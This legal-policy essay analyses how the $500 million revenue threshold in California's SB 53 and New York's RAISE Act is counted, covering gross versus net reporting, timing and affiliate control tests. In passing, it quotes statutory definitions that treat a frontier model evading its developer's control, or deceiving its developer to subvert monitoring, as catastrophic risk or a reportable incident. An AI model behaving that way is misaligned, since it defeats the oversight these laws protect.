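# The $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: how revenue is counted, whose revenue is added, and whether companies can restructure around it

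## What changes for an AI developer at $500 million in revenue?

California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), found that the amended text closely tracks California's, and long stretches of the two statutes are identical.

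Both laws are about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

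Both laws mostly require developers to disclose information, report and tell the truth. A developer owes more of these duties if its revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither law forbids a developer to release a model because it is dangerous. The original RAISE Act prohibited the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly outside audit, but Cooley notes that the 2026 amendment removed both rules.

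### The model first, then the company

The test has two steps, and the first concerns the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from a broad data set and can adapt to many different tasks. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second without pause. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification the developer makes later, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run has ended.

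A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, regardless of revenue. A lab without a finished model qualifies if it has begun a training run and intends to use enough computing power for a frontier model. New York's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies, partnerships and other nongovernmental organizations, so nonprofit status does not exempt a lab.

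At the second step, a frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in "annual gross revenues" during the previous calendar year. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches California's word for word, except that California also gives the sum in figures. Affiliates are, roughly, companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Neither law defines annual gross revenues.

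The revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that has never begun to train a frontier model has no duties under either law, however much AI it uses. A start-up with one frontier model is a frontier developer and has the basic duties even if it has no customers.

Section 1425 of New York's law, set out in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the 2026 amendment, limits the law to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. SB 53 has no such clause. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, takes this to mean that SB 53 may reach developers outside California, but Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply beyond the state's borders.

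The other limit is for universities. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The exemption probably wouldn't cover a university that trained a frontier model and sold access to it, at least as to the sale. The section also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. California has no academic exemption. As SB 53 is written, a large private university with more than $500 million in annual revenue could become a large frontier developer by training a single frontier model for research.

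### What a developer owes on each side of the line

The table below lists the duties. California's come from SB 53 as signed, and New York's come mainly from the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) and *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Developers in New York will report to DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

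| Duty | Who owes it | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to DIGIT |
| Alert a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
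| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No such rule in the Act |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers only | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers only | Yes | Yes |
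| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers only | Yes | Yes |
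| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers | Large frontier developers only | Yes | No such rule in the Act |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers only | No such rule in the Act | Yes |

The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer could complete all seven without mentioning danger. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Either kind of developer can include this information in a model card or system card, which AI companies often publish with a new model anyway.

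The biggest addition is the frontier AI framework. In it, the developer explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, how it responds to incidents, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations but must then comply with what it wrote, so a state can enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary company policy. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can weaken the framework, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

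California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster treats the two requirements as identical. Most developers probably will too, though a New York regulator who thought a framework too vague could cite the words "in detail".

Incident reporting does not depend on revenue at all. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) at one point describes New York's 72-hour rule as a duty of large developers, but section 1422 places it on "a frontier developer" without any reference to size. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

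- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring this out, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

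Only the deception case can arise before any harm has happened. The theft of a model's weights does not qualify unless someone is hurt. New York's 72 hours can also start earlier than California's 15 days, which run from the discovery of the incident. The New York period can start once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The whistleblower rules that SB 53 added to California's Labor Code apply to frontier developers of every size. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of SB 53, or about a catastrophic risk that puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical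 safety incidents are covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Above $500 million, a California developer must also run an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. It must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. New York's law has no equivalent requirement. The original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers from retaliation, but according to Cooley, the 2026 amendment dropped that section.

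### Fines and lawsuits

A developer above the $500 million line can also be fined for breaching these duties. Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and applies it only to large frontier developers. They can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

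The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lists the same four failures and likewise names only large frontier developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. The state's Attorney General brings the case, and members of the public cannot sue under the RAISE Act. EconoTimes reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. A separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies to failures involving the disclosure statement.

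These fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A large frontier developer and its affiliates by definition have more than $500 million in combined annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue and a $3 million fine is less than 0.6 percent. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and neither statute has a rule for counting violations.

Neither law's penalty section covers frontier developers below $500 million in revenue, so they face no fine under these laws for breaching the duties in the table. They still break the law in both states if they release a model without a transparency report, hide an incident or lie about catastrophic risk. Davis Polk points out this gap in New York for false statements about catastrophic risk, and the wording of section 1427 leaves the same gap for missing reports. Both laws preserve duties and remedies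 under other law, so a prosecutor might find another statute to use against a smaller developer, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act identifies one.

In California, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. The employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a more demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins and can order temporary relief during the case. This protection extends to reports about duties that carry no fine. If a safety engineer at a small lab tells the Attorney General that the lab concealed an incident, the lab may not fire the engineer for it, even though the Attorney General cannot fine the lab under section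 22757.15.

### A lab with no revenue and no released model

Suppose a lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. The lab has no revenue, and no company with revenue controls it.

The lab became a frontier developer when it started the training run. But it has not "deployed" anything, because in both laws deploying means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Internal use does not count, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model, so the lab could bring in external testers without triggering the transparency report. It does not need a framework or have to send either state its assessments of the risks of internal use, since only large frontier developers must do these things.

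The lab does have to report critical safety incidents, including any that happen during internal use. If the model deceived its developers to get around their monitoring, as the definition describes, the lab would have to report it to California within 15 days and, from January 2027, to New York within 72 hours if the lab did any of the work there. Both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so the public would not see them. Anything the lab says about catastrophic risk must not be materially misleading, and in California the lab must also follow the whistleblower rules. The lab would not be fined under either law for breaching the reporting or honesty duties.

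Now suppose that a company with $600 million in revenue last year controls the lab, but nothing else changes. The parent is an affiliate, so its revenue counts and the lab is a large frontier developer. The lab must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it decides whether to use a model extensively in-house and how it handles the risk that the model circumvents oversight. It must regularly send the authorities summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, and give its California safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously. Although nobody outside the lab has ever used the model, the lab can be fined up to $1 million if it does not follow its own framework.

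## What counts as annual gross revenue, and for which year?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "annual gross revenues". The phrase appears once in each law's list of definitions, in the definition of a large frontier developer. Neither list refers to tax law or accounting standards for its meaning.

A few points are still clear from the wording. "Gross" means before costs, so a lab that takes in $600 million from customers and spends $3 billion on chips and salaries exceeds the threshold, even though it lost $2.4 billion. "In the preceding calendar year" excludes annualized revenue. AI companies often announce this figure, which scales recent sales up to a full year. A lab that began selling in November and took in $50 million in each of the last two months could announce annualized revenue of $600 million, but its revenue for the year would be only $100 million. Because revenue must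 be "in excess of" the threshold, a lab with exactly $500 million doesn't meet the test.

Neither law limits the count to revenue from AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written while the bill was still before the Legislature, pointed this out and cited a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. A supermarket chain on that list would become a large frontier developer on the day it started a big enough training run, even if it had never sold AI.

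Neither law limits the count to sales in the state. A lab with $20 million of sales in California and $490 million elsewhere has $510 million in revenue. If some of that revenue is in euros or yen, the lab has to choose an exchange rate, because neither law specifies one.

### Investors' money, interest and gifts

Money from investors almost certainly doesn't count. In ordinary accounting, issuing shares adds owners and borrowing adds debt, but neither earns revenue. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, lists money raised separately from revenue. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and had revenue of $16.286 billion in the six months to that date. If fundraising counted, a lab with no customers could pass the $500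 million threshold by closing one large investment round.

It is less clear whether the interest on that money counts as revenue. Suppose a lab has raised $15 billion, sells nothing, and keeps the money in government bonds that pay 4 percent. It earns $600 million a year in interest. Companies outside the finance industry usually report interest as "other income", separately from revenue, so the lab's accounts would probably show no revenue. But a regulator who read "gross revenues" to mean all income would count the interest, which would put the lab over the $500 million threshold.

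Investment gains raise a similar problem, mostly for companies that own stakes in labs. Rijo reports that in one quarter of early 2026, Amazon booked more income from its investment in Anthropic than it earned from advertising. Such income can come from a rise in the estimated value of shares the company still holds, which would be hard to call gross revenue because nobody has paid anything. Sales of shares are less clear. If a company buys shares for $400 million and sells them for $550 million, it receives $550 million but gains only $150 million. Neither law specifies which figure to use, or whether to count the sale at all.

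Donations matter because neither law exempts nonprofit labs. US nonprofits normally record gifts and grants as revenue, so a nonprofit lab with no customers would report more than $500 million of revenue if it received a $600 million gift. The lab could argue that "gross revenues" means sales, but its financial statements would be evidence against it. A nonprofit may also have to record most of an unconditional multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. A pledge of $100 million a year for seven years could therefore put the lab above the threshold for one year and leave it below for the other six.

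Labs also receive payment in kind. A cloud company might give a lab $300 million worth of computing for the right to sell its model. That looks like revenue, because the lab has sold something. The same computing given in return for shares looks like an investment. Many deals between labs and cloud companies combine investment, computing and the resale of models, so someone would have to work out how much of the computing was payment for resale rights and how much was for shares.

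### Gross or net, when a partner makes the sale

A more common problem arises when customers buy a lab's model from a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Suppose that customers pay $620 million in a year for a lab's model, all of it through one cloud reseller, which keeps 25 percent. The reseller keeps $155 million and passes $465 million to the lab. There are two ways to record this:

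- Under gross reporting, the lab records $620 million as revenue and the reseller's $155 million as an expense.
- Under net reporting, the lab records only the $465 million that it receives.

The lab is a large frontier developer the following year only if it reports revenue gross, even though its customers, profit and model are the same either way. If the reseller takes a 25 percent cut and handles every sale, the choice matters for any lab whose customers pay between $500 million and about $667 million in total. If only half the sales go through the reseller, the top of that range falls to about $571 million.

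AI companies differ in how they count sales made through partners. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic records the full value of sales through its cloud partners and lists the partners' cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The evidence for Anthropic is better because *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found in the company's S-1 that it records cloud-marketplace sales gross, whereas Axios's account of OpenAI relies partly on reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

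How much revenue a company reports from the sale depends on whether it is the principal, which reports gross revenue, or the agent, which reports only its fee. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that this turns on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She added that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, and that neither approach is necessarily wrong.

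The gap between gross and net revenue depends on the cloud partner's cut. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by about 6 to 10 percent. If roughly 48 percent of revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, that implies an average cut of about 13 to 21 percent on those sales. OpenAI may keep a much smaller share. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, by the research firm Futurum, puts it at about 20 cents of each dollar that a customer spends through a cloud partner. Both companies are far above $500 million under either method. But a smaller lab that received 20 cents on the dollar and reported net could have customers spending $2.5 billion a year on its model and still not exceed the threshold.

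The word "gross" seems to favor the higher figure, since the reseller's cut resembles any other cost of making a sale. But the cut is the lab's cost only if the whole $620 million was the lab's revenue. If the reseller buys access from the lab at a wholesale price and sells it on its own account, the lab's gross revenue is $465 million, because that is everything the lab charged. The main evidence would be the contract's terms on who sets the price, who has to fix the service when it fails, and who loses money if the customer doesn't pay.

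Neither law requires a developer to follow its published accounts, so the Attorney General of either state could argue for another method. California courts must construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, which favors counting $620 million. But a lab that kept $465 million could cite the Legislature's findings, which also mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Its case would be fairly strong if its auditors had approved net reporting for years before anyone asked about SB 53, and much weaker if it had switched methods in the year it approached $500 million.

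SB 53 provides a way to raise the problem. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can determine their status early and simply, and whether outsiders can verify it. The gross or net question makes a company's status harder to determine, and harder to verify because outsiders usually can't read its contracts with resellers.

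### The preceding calendar year

A developer's status in any year depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so current sales do not affect that status until the next January.

A hypothetical lab that has already trained a frontier model and has no affiliates earns $180 million in 2025, $900 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027.

| Year | Revenue during the year | Revenue in the preceding year | Status during the year |
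|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $900 million | $180 million | Frontier developer |
| 2027 | $450 million | $900 million | Large frontier developer |
| 2028 | Does not affect status in 2028 | $450 million | Frontier developer |

The lab counts as large only in 2027. During 2026 it has none of the heavier duties, however fast its monthly sales grow, and it can release new models without a frontier AI framework. In 2027 it has the heavier duties all year, even though its revenue has halved, and they lapse in 2028.

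The delay gives a growing lab some warning. If the $900 million came in evenly, at $75 million a month, the lab would pass $500 million in July 2026 and have more than five months to write its framework. If most of the money came in December, it would have a few weeks. Neither definition has a grace period for a developer that has just passed $500 million.

A lab's revenue can change a lot during the lag. Anthropic's was $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo. The first year that counted under SB 53 was 2025. If the law had applied a year earlier, Anthropic would have been below the $500 million threshold throughout 2025, counting only its own revenue, even as that revenue grew almost twelvefold.

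The change of status in January can also affect liability for events in December. Suppose the lab in the table discovers a critical safety incident on December 20, 2026. California's 15-day deadline for reporting it falls on January 4, 2027. The lab was too small for SB 53's civil penalty on December 20, but by the deadline it is a large frontier developer. The natural reading is that the Attorney General could seek a penalty if the lab never files the report.

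Companies near the $500 million threshold will have very little time to determine whether they must register in New York when the law takes effect. Large frontier developers must register with the state by that day, January 1, 2027, as EconoTimes reported. But whether a developer is large on that day depends on its 2026 revenue, and 2026 ends the day before. Companies need days or weeks to close their books for December, and auditors need longer. A developer that expects $700 million can register early, but one that expects between $490 million and $510 million has to guess whether it is over the threshold or register as a precaution.

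Later accounting corrections could also change whether a lab is covered. Suppose a lab counts $503 million in January and begins to comply, but in April its auditors move $6 million of sales into the following year, which lowers its revenue for the preceding year to $497 million. On a plain reading, it was never a large frontier developer. A correction that pushes revenue above $500 million is more dangerous for a lab, because it would turn out to have lacked a required framework for months.

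Timing matters for the same reason, and neither law specifies whether revenue counts when the customer pays or when the lab provides the service. If a customer pays $60 million in December for a year of service, a lab that counts cash when it arrives would include the full amount in that year's revenue. Standard US accounting would put most of it in the following year.

The laws use the calendar year, so a company whose financial year runs from July to June has to combine halves of two financial years. Suppose such a lab earns $80 million in the first half of 2026, $150 million in the second half and $400 million in the first half of 2027. Its annual accounts to June 2027 show $550 million, but it stays below the $500 million threshold for the rest of 2027 because its revenue in calendar 2026 was $230 million. A company whose financial year ends in January needs monthly figures, because none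 of its quarters end in December.

A company founded in 2027 has no revenue for 2026, so on the simplest reading it cannot be a large frontier developer in 2027 on its own revenue, no matter how much it earns that year. It can still be one if its affiliates had enough revenue in 2026. A company that started selling in October 2026 and earned $150 million by the end of December would probably count $150 million, because the definition covers what the company "had" in the calendar year. Someone could argue that "annual" requires scaling this up to $600 million for a full year. Some tax laws do scale up short years and attribute a predecessor's receipts to a new company, but the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain neither rule.

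### How California defined revenue for its climate laws

California had already set revenue thresholds without defining revenue in two climate disclosure laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have total annual revenues above $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks. The California Air Resources Board, which administers both laws, had to decide what counted as revenue.

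In its final regulation, the agency returned to the definition of revenue it had first offered at a public workshop, according to Goodwin's *California climate disclosure laws key scoping concepts* (2026). Revenue means "gross receipts" under section 25120(f)(2) of California's Revenue and Taxation Code. Gross receipts are what a company receives for selling property, performing services or letting others use its property or capital, including the value of payments in kind, without subtracting the cost of what it sold. They exclude loan principal, money from issuing the company's own shares, and generally what a corporate treasury earns by investing spare cash.

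This definition would answer several of the questions that SB 53 leaves open. The lab with $15 billion in government bonds and no customers would probably fall below the $500 million threshold. Computing received as payment for a model would count at its market value. The definition would not settle whether revenue is counted gross or net, because someone would still have to decide whether the lab or the reseller had sold the service to the customer. The question of whether gifts to nonprofits count would rarely arise, because the California Air Resources Board's proposed text, in *California Climate Disclosures* (2025), exempts tax-exempt nonprofit organizations. The definition applies only to the climate laws, so a court or an Attorney General interpreting SB 53 could borrow it but would not have to.

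Revenue was also hard to check because many private companies don't publish it. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tied the threshold to the gross receipts that companies report to the Franchise Tax Board, the state's income tax agency. Its *CARB approves climate transparency regulation for entities doing business in California* explains that this would make the rules easier to implement and verify. The proposed text also required companies to keep revenue records for five years and provide them on request. SB 53 has no record-keeping rule for revenue.

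The agency's rule also sets how close a company's ties to California must be. It covers a company that does business for profit in the state and either has its legal or commercial home there or makes enough sales there. Greenberg Traurig's *CARB adopts initial climate disclosure reporting regulations* puts the sales threshold at $757,070 for 2025 and reports that the agency dropped the tax code's alternative tests, based on property and payroll, because it considered those thresholds too low. SB 53 has no minimum for sales in the state.

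Companies near a threshold can also move back and forth across it. The agency therefore chose to use the lower of a company's revenues in its two previous fiscal years, so a company is covered only after two years in a row above the threshold. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *CARB opens rulemaking on SB 253 and SB 261*, the agency wanted to reduce turnover in which companies are covered caused by one-time transactions, restructuring or a single year of unusually high revenue. SB 261's $500 million threshold has had little testing in practice so far because, as Mondaq's *CARB finalizes initial rulemaking package for SB 253 and SB 261* notes, a federal appeals court has blocked enforcement of the law.

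A two-year rule would make the lag much longer for AI developers. The lab that earned $180 million, $900 million and $450 million would not count as large in 2027, when the lower of the previous two years' figures is $180 million, or in 2028, when it is $450 million. Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024, so, counting only its own revenue, it would have been exempt from SB 53's heavier duties for all of 2026, even though it earned $11.555 billion in the second quarter of that year alone.

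## Whose revenue is added to the developer's own?

The $500 million test adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. Both laws define an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through other companies. The specified person here is the frontier developer, so the count starts with the company that trained the model.

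The test adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. Affiliates include any company or individual that directly or indirectly controls the developer, any company the developer directly or indirectly controls, and any company that has the same controller. For example, a hotel chain and an AI lab with one owner are affiliates even if they have never done business with each other, so the hotel chain's revenue counts toward the lab's $500 million.

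The revenue of a lab's customers, suppliers, lenders and ordinary shareholders does not count unless they control the lab. The revenue of an affiliate's minority owners does not count either. Suppose a lab's parent owns 60 percent of a retailer and a pension fund owns the other 40 percent. The retailer's revenue counts, but the pension fund's does not, because the fund does not control the lab and is not controlled by the lab's parent.

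### What "control" could mean

Neither law defines "control". The term is not among the 16 definitions in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) or the 12 in California's SB 53. A court or regulator would have to take the meaning from elsewhere. American law has several tests for control, and they give different answers for an owner with less than half of a company.

The closest match to the states' definition of an affiliate is in Rule 405 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Securities Lawyer 101's *What Is a Control Person* reproduces the rule's definition, which is almost the same but puts the phrases in a different order. The SEC defines control as the power to decide, directly or through someone else, how a person is managed and what policies it follows. This power can be held through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise", according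 to the text on Casemine, a legal database.

Rule 405 is the standard a court is most likely to use for "control." A lab could argue that the drafters knew the SEC's definitions of both "affiliate" and "control" and chose to copy only the first. But a court has to give "control" some meaning, and drafters who copy the SEC's definition of "affiliate" probably expect readers to use its definition of "control" too.

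The rule sets no percentage for control, though. A federal court, in an opinion published by vLex, wrote that control "cannot be precisely defined" before quoting the rule. A majority of the votes is enough. Below that, the answer depends on the facts, and courts have found control at fairly low levels. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) describes a 1912 case in which the US Supreme Court found that Union Pacific controlled another railroad with 37.5 percent of its stock, later 46 percent. The Supreme Court also considered why Union Pacific had bought the shares and that its president had become president of the other railroad. In later cases, it refused to hold that control always requires at least a third of the votes. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means estimated in 1932 that a shareholder needed at least about 15 percent to control a company without management's support.

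Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, surveyed statutory definitions of control and concluded that all of them consider actual power as well as share counts. Many also presume control at 20 or 25 percent of the votes. His survey is good evidence of what "control" usually means in American statutes. But the laws he chose use the word to cover the people who actually run a company and to stop them from imposing unfair deals on it. SB 53 uses it to decide whose revenue to add, and the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are supposed to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". Whoever directs a lab isn't always the one who funds it. A lab that wanted a stricter test could also cite Delaware's recent adoption of a narrower, more formal definition of a controlling stockholder in its own corporate law.

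Section 160 of California's Corporations Code is another possible source. It appears to use the power-to-direct test for most purposes and a majority of the votes for a few. It would be persuasive authority at most, because SB 53 is in the Business and Professions Code.

Federal merger rules are much easier to apply. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government beforehand, and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule determines which companies are grouped together. Under the rule as amended to 1987, one company controls another if it holds at least 50 percent of the voting securities or has a contractual power to name at least half of the directors. For a partnership or another body without voting shares, control means a right to half of the profits, or to half of the assets if it dissolves. Outsiders could also check a 50 percent test more easily than they could assess a company's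 power over another in general. But neither legislature wrote 50 percent into its law, and a court would need a reason to adopt that threshold.

New York has stricter tests in areas that the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT's parent agency, already supervises. The New York State Senate's *Acquisition by companies of control of banking institutions* (2014) uses the power-to-direct test for banks and presumes control at 10 percent of the voting stock. The state's Insurance Law, also published by the New York State Senate, has the same presumption. Another section of the Banking Law, in FindLaw's *Changes in control*, uses 25 percent for a different group of licensed businesses.

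Unlike these laws, the RAISE Act has no presumption that shifts the burden of proof onto the company. A regulator who applies those laws every day might think of 10 percent as normal, but a lab could fairly reply that New York's legislature knows how to write a presumption when it wants one. DIGIT might be able to settle the matter for New York because, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, it can adopt rules to implement the Act.

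### A worked example

Suppose a holding company, H, earned $50 million last year. It owns all of A, an AI lab that earned $40 million and has trained a frontier model. It also owns 60 percent of B, a retailer that earned $450 million, and 30 percent of C, a manufacturer that earned $2 billion. H has no other influence over C.

H controls both A and B, so H and B are A's affiliates. C is not, assuming that 30 percent alone doesn't give H control of it. If B's revenue counts in full, the total is $50 million + $40 million + $450 million = $540 million, and A is a large frontier developer. If only H's 60 percent share of B's revenue counts, B adds $270 million, the total is $360 million, and A is well below the threshold.

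The wording supports counting all of B's revenue. An affiliate is a person, the test uses what the developer and its affiliates "collectively had", and B had $450 million. Neither definition mentions ownership percentages, which a proportionate count would need. A proportionate count would also leave out all of B's revenue if a company controlled B by contract and owned no shares in it, even though the two would be affiliates.

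Other rules also attribute all of a controlled business to the company that controls it. In one FTC example, a company is entitled to half of the profits of two partnerships, and each partnership is entitled to a third of the profits of a joint venture. Only a third of the venture's profits will reach the company, but the FTC attributes the partnerships' full two-thirds to it, so the company controls the venture. Similarly, under standard US accounting, H's consolidated accounts would normally include all of B's revenue and show the other owners' interest separately. The best argument for counting only 60 percent of B's revenue is that H doesn't benefit from the rest, but that would matter more if the test measured profit instead of revenue.

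Sales between affiliates are harder to count. Suppose all of A's $40 million came from sales to B. Consolidated accounts leave out sales within a group, so the total would fall from $540 million to exactly $500 million. A would then not be large, because the test requires revenue "in excess of" $500 million.

The text gives less guidance here. "Collectively" may mean that the group counts as a single business, which earns nothing by selling to itself. Or it may mean that the separate totals are added together, and "gross" is a reason to subtract nothing from the sum. The single-business reading makes more sense for this test. Suppose a lab with no other affiliates has $300 million of outside sales and sets up a subsidiary to handle them. The lab sells to the subsidiary for $290 million, and the subsidiary sells to customers for $300 million. The separate totals now add up to $590 million,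 although the same customers are paying the same amount for the same model. Neither legislature is likely to have wanted that change to make the lab a large frontier developer. Still, an Attorney General could argue for $540 million in A's case, and in California could cite the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally. If A had sold to C instead of B, the $40 million would count on either reading, because C is outside the group.

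The 30 percent stake in C could matter more than either of these questions. The table below counts all of B's revenue and assumes no sales between affiliates.

| Test of control | Does H control C? | Total for A |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 405: power to direct management and policies | No, since H has no influence beyond its 30 percent and that is not enough to direct C | $540 million |
| Federal merger notification: 50 percent of the votes, or power to name half of the directors | No | $540 million |
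| New York banking and insurance law: power to direct, presumed at 10 percent | Yes, unless H can show that it lacks the power | $2.54 billion, or $540 million if H succeeds |

A is over the threshold in every row, but only because B's revenue is counted. If H sold its stake in B, A's total would be $90 million under the Rule 405 and merger tests, but $2.09 billion under an unrebutted 10 percent presumption.

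### Founders and minority investors

An individual can be an affiliate. New York's definition of a person includes individuals. SB 53 doesn't define the term, but it requires developers to give "a natural person" a way to contact them, which suggests that "person" alone covers both people and companies. So if a founder owns a lab with no revenue and has 55 percent of the votes in a car-parts maker with $2 billion in revenue, the lab is a large frontier developer, even if the founder never moves money, staff or technology between the two. The FTC's merger rule likewise groups two corporations together if one individual controls both.

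The founder's own income may count too, because the founder is personally an affiliate. Rent from an office building looks like revenue, while a salary doesn't in ordinary usage, but the laws have no rule on what counts as an individual's gross revenues.

Many founders have less than half of the votes. A founder who owns 20 percent of a widely held company, chairs it and chose most of its senior managers might well control it under Rule 405. Being chair alone probably wouldn't be enough. New York's banking and insurance laws both provide that nobody controls a company solely by being an officer or director, and a court might apply the same idea to a hired chief executive who runs two companies but owns neither. If a founder has 30 percent of the votes and the founder's spouse has 25 percent, the FTC attributes all 55 percent to each of them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a family rule,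 so the state would have to prove that one spouse directs the company or that they direct it together.

Control matters most for outside investors, because a single large company's revenue can exceed the threshold on its own. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue buys 25 percent of a lab that earns $80 million. The company can name two of the lab's seven directors and can veto a sale of the lab, an issue of new shares or a change to its founding documents. Under the merger rule, the company does not control the lab. Under Rule 405 it probably doesn't either, because the vetoes protect its investment without letting it run the business. The company's revenue would then not be added to the lab's, and the lab would remain an ordinary frontier developer.

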